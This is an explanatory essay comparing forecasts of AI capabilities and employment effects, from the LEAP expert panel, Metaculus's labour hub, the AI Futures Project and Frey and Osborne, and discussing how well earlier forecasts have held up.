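*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more current survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel, known as LEAP, answers new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research; 1,022 members of the public; and 58 "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests.

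The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts, collected from at least 264 experts and superforecasters between April 20 and May 11, 2026. For these forecasts, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

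The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that possibility gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers.

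The AGI question is about what the panel will agree on, and an earlier question of this kind caused confusion. In its first results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% despite giving rapid progress no chance. The Institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is better because it asks for a probability, although a panel could still disagree about whether a system meets the definition.

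### What Metaculus forecasters expect for jobs

Metaculus is an online platform that lets anyone submit forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecasts employment, not what AI can do. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the site combines these using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Five professional forecasters with strong records also take part and must explain their reasoning. Data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will settle the questions about occupations.

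The table shows forecasts, as of December 5, 2026, of how the number of people employed will change from its 2025 level. Its 2030 questions had 32 to 45 forecasters each, and its 2035 questions had 45 to 61. The last column shows the range that has a 50% chance of containing the outcome, according to the combined forecast.

| Occupation | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
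| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
| School teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Designers | −4.9% | −7.9% | −25.7% to +6.2% |
| Sales representatives for services | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
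| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All US employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

Software developers have the largest expected fall, but it is only about 1% a year, and the forecasters think an increase is quite possible. Nursing is the only occupation in the table whose range doesn't include zero.

Metaculus forecasters attribute most of the changes they expect to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow about 3% over the next decade. On another Metaculus question, which is conditional on AI's benchmark scores no longer improving, the median forecast for 2035 is +0.7%. The forecasters therefore seem to expect further AI progress to lower employment by about three percentage points by 2035. This estimate is rough, since 48 people answered the conditional question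 and 61 answered the main one.

The forecasts have become milder since the hub opened. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave a 17.2% fall in employment by 2035 for the most exposed occupations. In the December forecasts, the three occupations with the largest expected falls averaged 9.6%. This is surprising, because AI improved quickly in the meantime. Forecasters may have noticed how little employment had changed, or different people may have joined. The two figures may also cover different occupations.

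The hub has one question about use, on the share of American workers who use AI daily. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a day would count. The share was 15% in May 2026. The median forecast is 52% for 2030 (middle half 38 to 65%) and 67% for 2035 (middle half 50 to 79%).

### Why the AI Futures Project expects so much in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the small team behind *AI 2027*, forecasts what AI will be able to do if nobody deliberately slows it down. Its main milestones are about AI research, because the team expects that AI that improves itself will soon learn other work.

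In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, until about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of METR's study of developers, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from there would take 8.9 doublings and give a date in spring 2030.

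Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply on November 10, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had almost doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the team takes this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. All six forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

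Their methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods use METR's report or Anthropic's figures on its own staff, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The team got the earliest date by running its August model and discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. Even with the most bullish author's settings, that model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. A model that gave the present such low odds may also be wrong about the future, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the miss.

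### The forecasts side by side

Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), deals with employment. It covers 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) gives the economists' forecasts of labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work.

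| Milestone | Kind of forecast | Median or probability | Spread | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on software tasks that take a person 8 hours | Ability | 2030 | Superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 |
| AI researchers that a company prefers to human ones | Ability | Likely in 2027 | Methods give February 2027 to mid-2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
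| AI able to automate all white-collar work | Ability | 35–65% before 2028 | Given as a range | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Ability | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 |
| Every task | Ability | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 |
| Every occupation | Ability | 2116 | 10% by 2037 | Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 |
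| US workers who use AI daily | Use | 67% in 2035 | 50–79% (middle half) | Metaculus, December 2026 |
| US employment, compared with 2025 | Employment | −2.2% in 2035 | −11.3% to +4.5% (middle half) | Metaculus, December 2026 |
| US labour-force participation if AI progresses rapidly | Employment | 55.0% in 2050 | 45.5–61.0% (10th to 90th percentile) | InvestmentNews, winter 2025–26 |

The panel's AGI and the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone are similar enough to compare. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give their milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028. Their milestone is also harder to meet, because the AI must beat top experts at virtually everything rather than the 90th percentile at most tasks, as in the panel's definition. The gap between the forecasts would therefore be wider if both used the same definition.

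Other differences explain part of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo. The panel answered before METR's report, did not assume that AI companies would go as fast as possible, and required a product on sale at a reasonable cost. But in August Kokotajlo had already put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029, so the new evidence explains only some of the gap, and most of it is a real disagreement.

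Forecasters can agree about future test scores and still disagree about dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster benchmark gains. But according to the essay, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ mainly over what benchmarks show. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, while Lifland's median forecast at the time was around 2031, and high scores alone won't settle their disagreement.

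Even if forecasters agreed about AI's abilities, they would still disagree about how those abilities would affect employment. The economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 59.2% if AI progresses slowly and 55.0% if it progresses rapidly, compared with 62.6% in 2025. These medians differ by only 4.2 points, but the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario span 15.5 points. On Metaculus, individual forecasts for software developers in 2035 are also about twice as far from the combined forecast as they are on a typical question.

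### Frey and Osborne's jobs at risk

The best-known older forecast about jobs is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's, which circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model and O*NET's job descriptions to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47% of American employment was in occupations with more than a 70% probability of computerisation.

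*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) had other experts in AI and robotics, and people outside the field, repeat the hand classification. The experts were more cautious than the outsiders about which occupations were at risk, so the 47% depends partly on who classified the first 70 occupations.

Frey and Osborne were estimating what would become technically possible over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but many people read the figure as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear. Employment has not followed that forecast. Accounting and bookkeeping services, for example, kept growing, and an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no general acceleration of job losses in occupations often named as at risk. Nobody can fairly call Frey and Osborne's estimate a failure yet, because a decade ended in 2023 but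 two decades end in 2033. It may never be possible to score the estimate clearly, since its deadline is so loose and there is no agreed test of whether a computer can do an occupation.

The order in which forecasters expected jobs to become automatable is easier to check. Frey and Osborne put software developers among the low-risk occupations. Ten years later, when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in the 2023 survey for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answer was computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 mentions. Programming has instead become one of the things AI does best. The researchers may have understood the difficulties of their own jobs better than those of other people's jobs.

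### Forecasts of test scores and research results

Many forecasts about AI's abilities have already been overtaken.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds by 2045 that AI can prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI did this by 2026 |
| Even odds by 2050 that AI can solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
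| 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) | 2025 | The same proof |
| Best 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Best 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, probably more than 4 in November |

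These forecasts all erred in the same direction, predicting dates that were too late or scores that were too low. But each allowed some chance of an earlier date or a higher score, so an early or high result doesn't prove it wrong. Cotra, for example, gave a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours.

The 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result close to what experts expected by the end of the year. If the 80% horizon is still between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, the best models had an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours in November. They may therefore have already reached the 8 hours that the median expert expected in 2030, although METR's new tasks make the comparison inexact.

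The experts' two answers also imply oddly different rates of growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the old trend, but reaching only 8 hours by 2030 implies one of roughly 20 months. They seem to have extended the old trend for a few months and then assumed that growth would slow a lot.

Another 2026 forecast was that models that have to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first, might have a time horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark in September 2026. The forecast is hard to score because "might" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

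Scoring long-range forecasts early can make the predicted dates look too late. Suppose people forecast ten milestones for 2045, and five will arrive earlier and five later. A reviewer in 2026 can score only the milestones that have already arrived, all of which came early. The forecasters would seem to have predicted dates that were much too late, although they had no bias.

Questions with a near deadline don't have this problem, and on those too, forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters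 Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results again outpaced most near-term forecasts.

*AI 2027* was wrong in the other direction. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate had risen to 70 to 90%. In November, the team calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The assessment of the scenario thus went from too fast to too slow within nine months, although these are different measures, and the forecasters chose them and graded their own work.

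Forecasters also differ in how much they revise their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP experts raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The experts may be updating too little or Kokotajlo too much, and the scores so far don't show which. But employers should not plan around a date that can move by more than a year in three months.

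### Forecasts of use and jobs

Far fewer forecasts about deployment have come due, and the ones about driverless cars and radiologists are famous largely because they failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is similarly unrepresentative because it collects the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and marked only one as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

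Two of the missed forecasts concern work. One was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say this has since come true at their companies, so the forecast was perhaps a year early for them and further off for everyone else. The other was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Some programmers were already using agents that year, so whether this forecast missed depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

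Ordinary American firms have done better, predicting their own AI use six months ahead with rough accuracy. Predicting a firm's own use over six months is much easier than predicting when a whole industry will change.

No long-range forecast of AI's effect on jobs can be fully judged yet. An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is evidence against predictions of large job losses by now, but it fits nearly all the forecasts in the tables above, which predict little change before 2030.

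The evidence therefore supports only half of the idea that forecasters expect gains in test scores too late and deployment too early. Since about 2022, experts and superforecasters have clearly tended to underestimate AI's scores, but there is no comparable record for deployment. The failed deployment forecasts came mostly from company leaders and other enthusiasts, who sometimes predicted abilities too early as well. For example, one missed prediction in the Ledger was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The pattern may depend more on who makes the forecasts than on what they are about. Testing this would require the same people to forecast both AI's abilities and its use, with fixed deadlines for each.

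LEAP and Metaculus are beginning to collect such forecasts, but the first results on jobs may be inconclusive. Metaculus forecasters expect total employment in 2027 to be the same as in 2025 and the number of software developers to be 1.4% lower. Ordinary changes in hiring could easily hide a fall that small.
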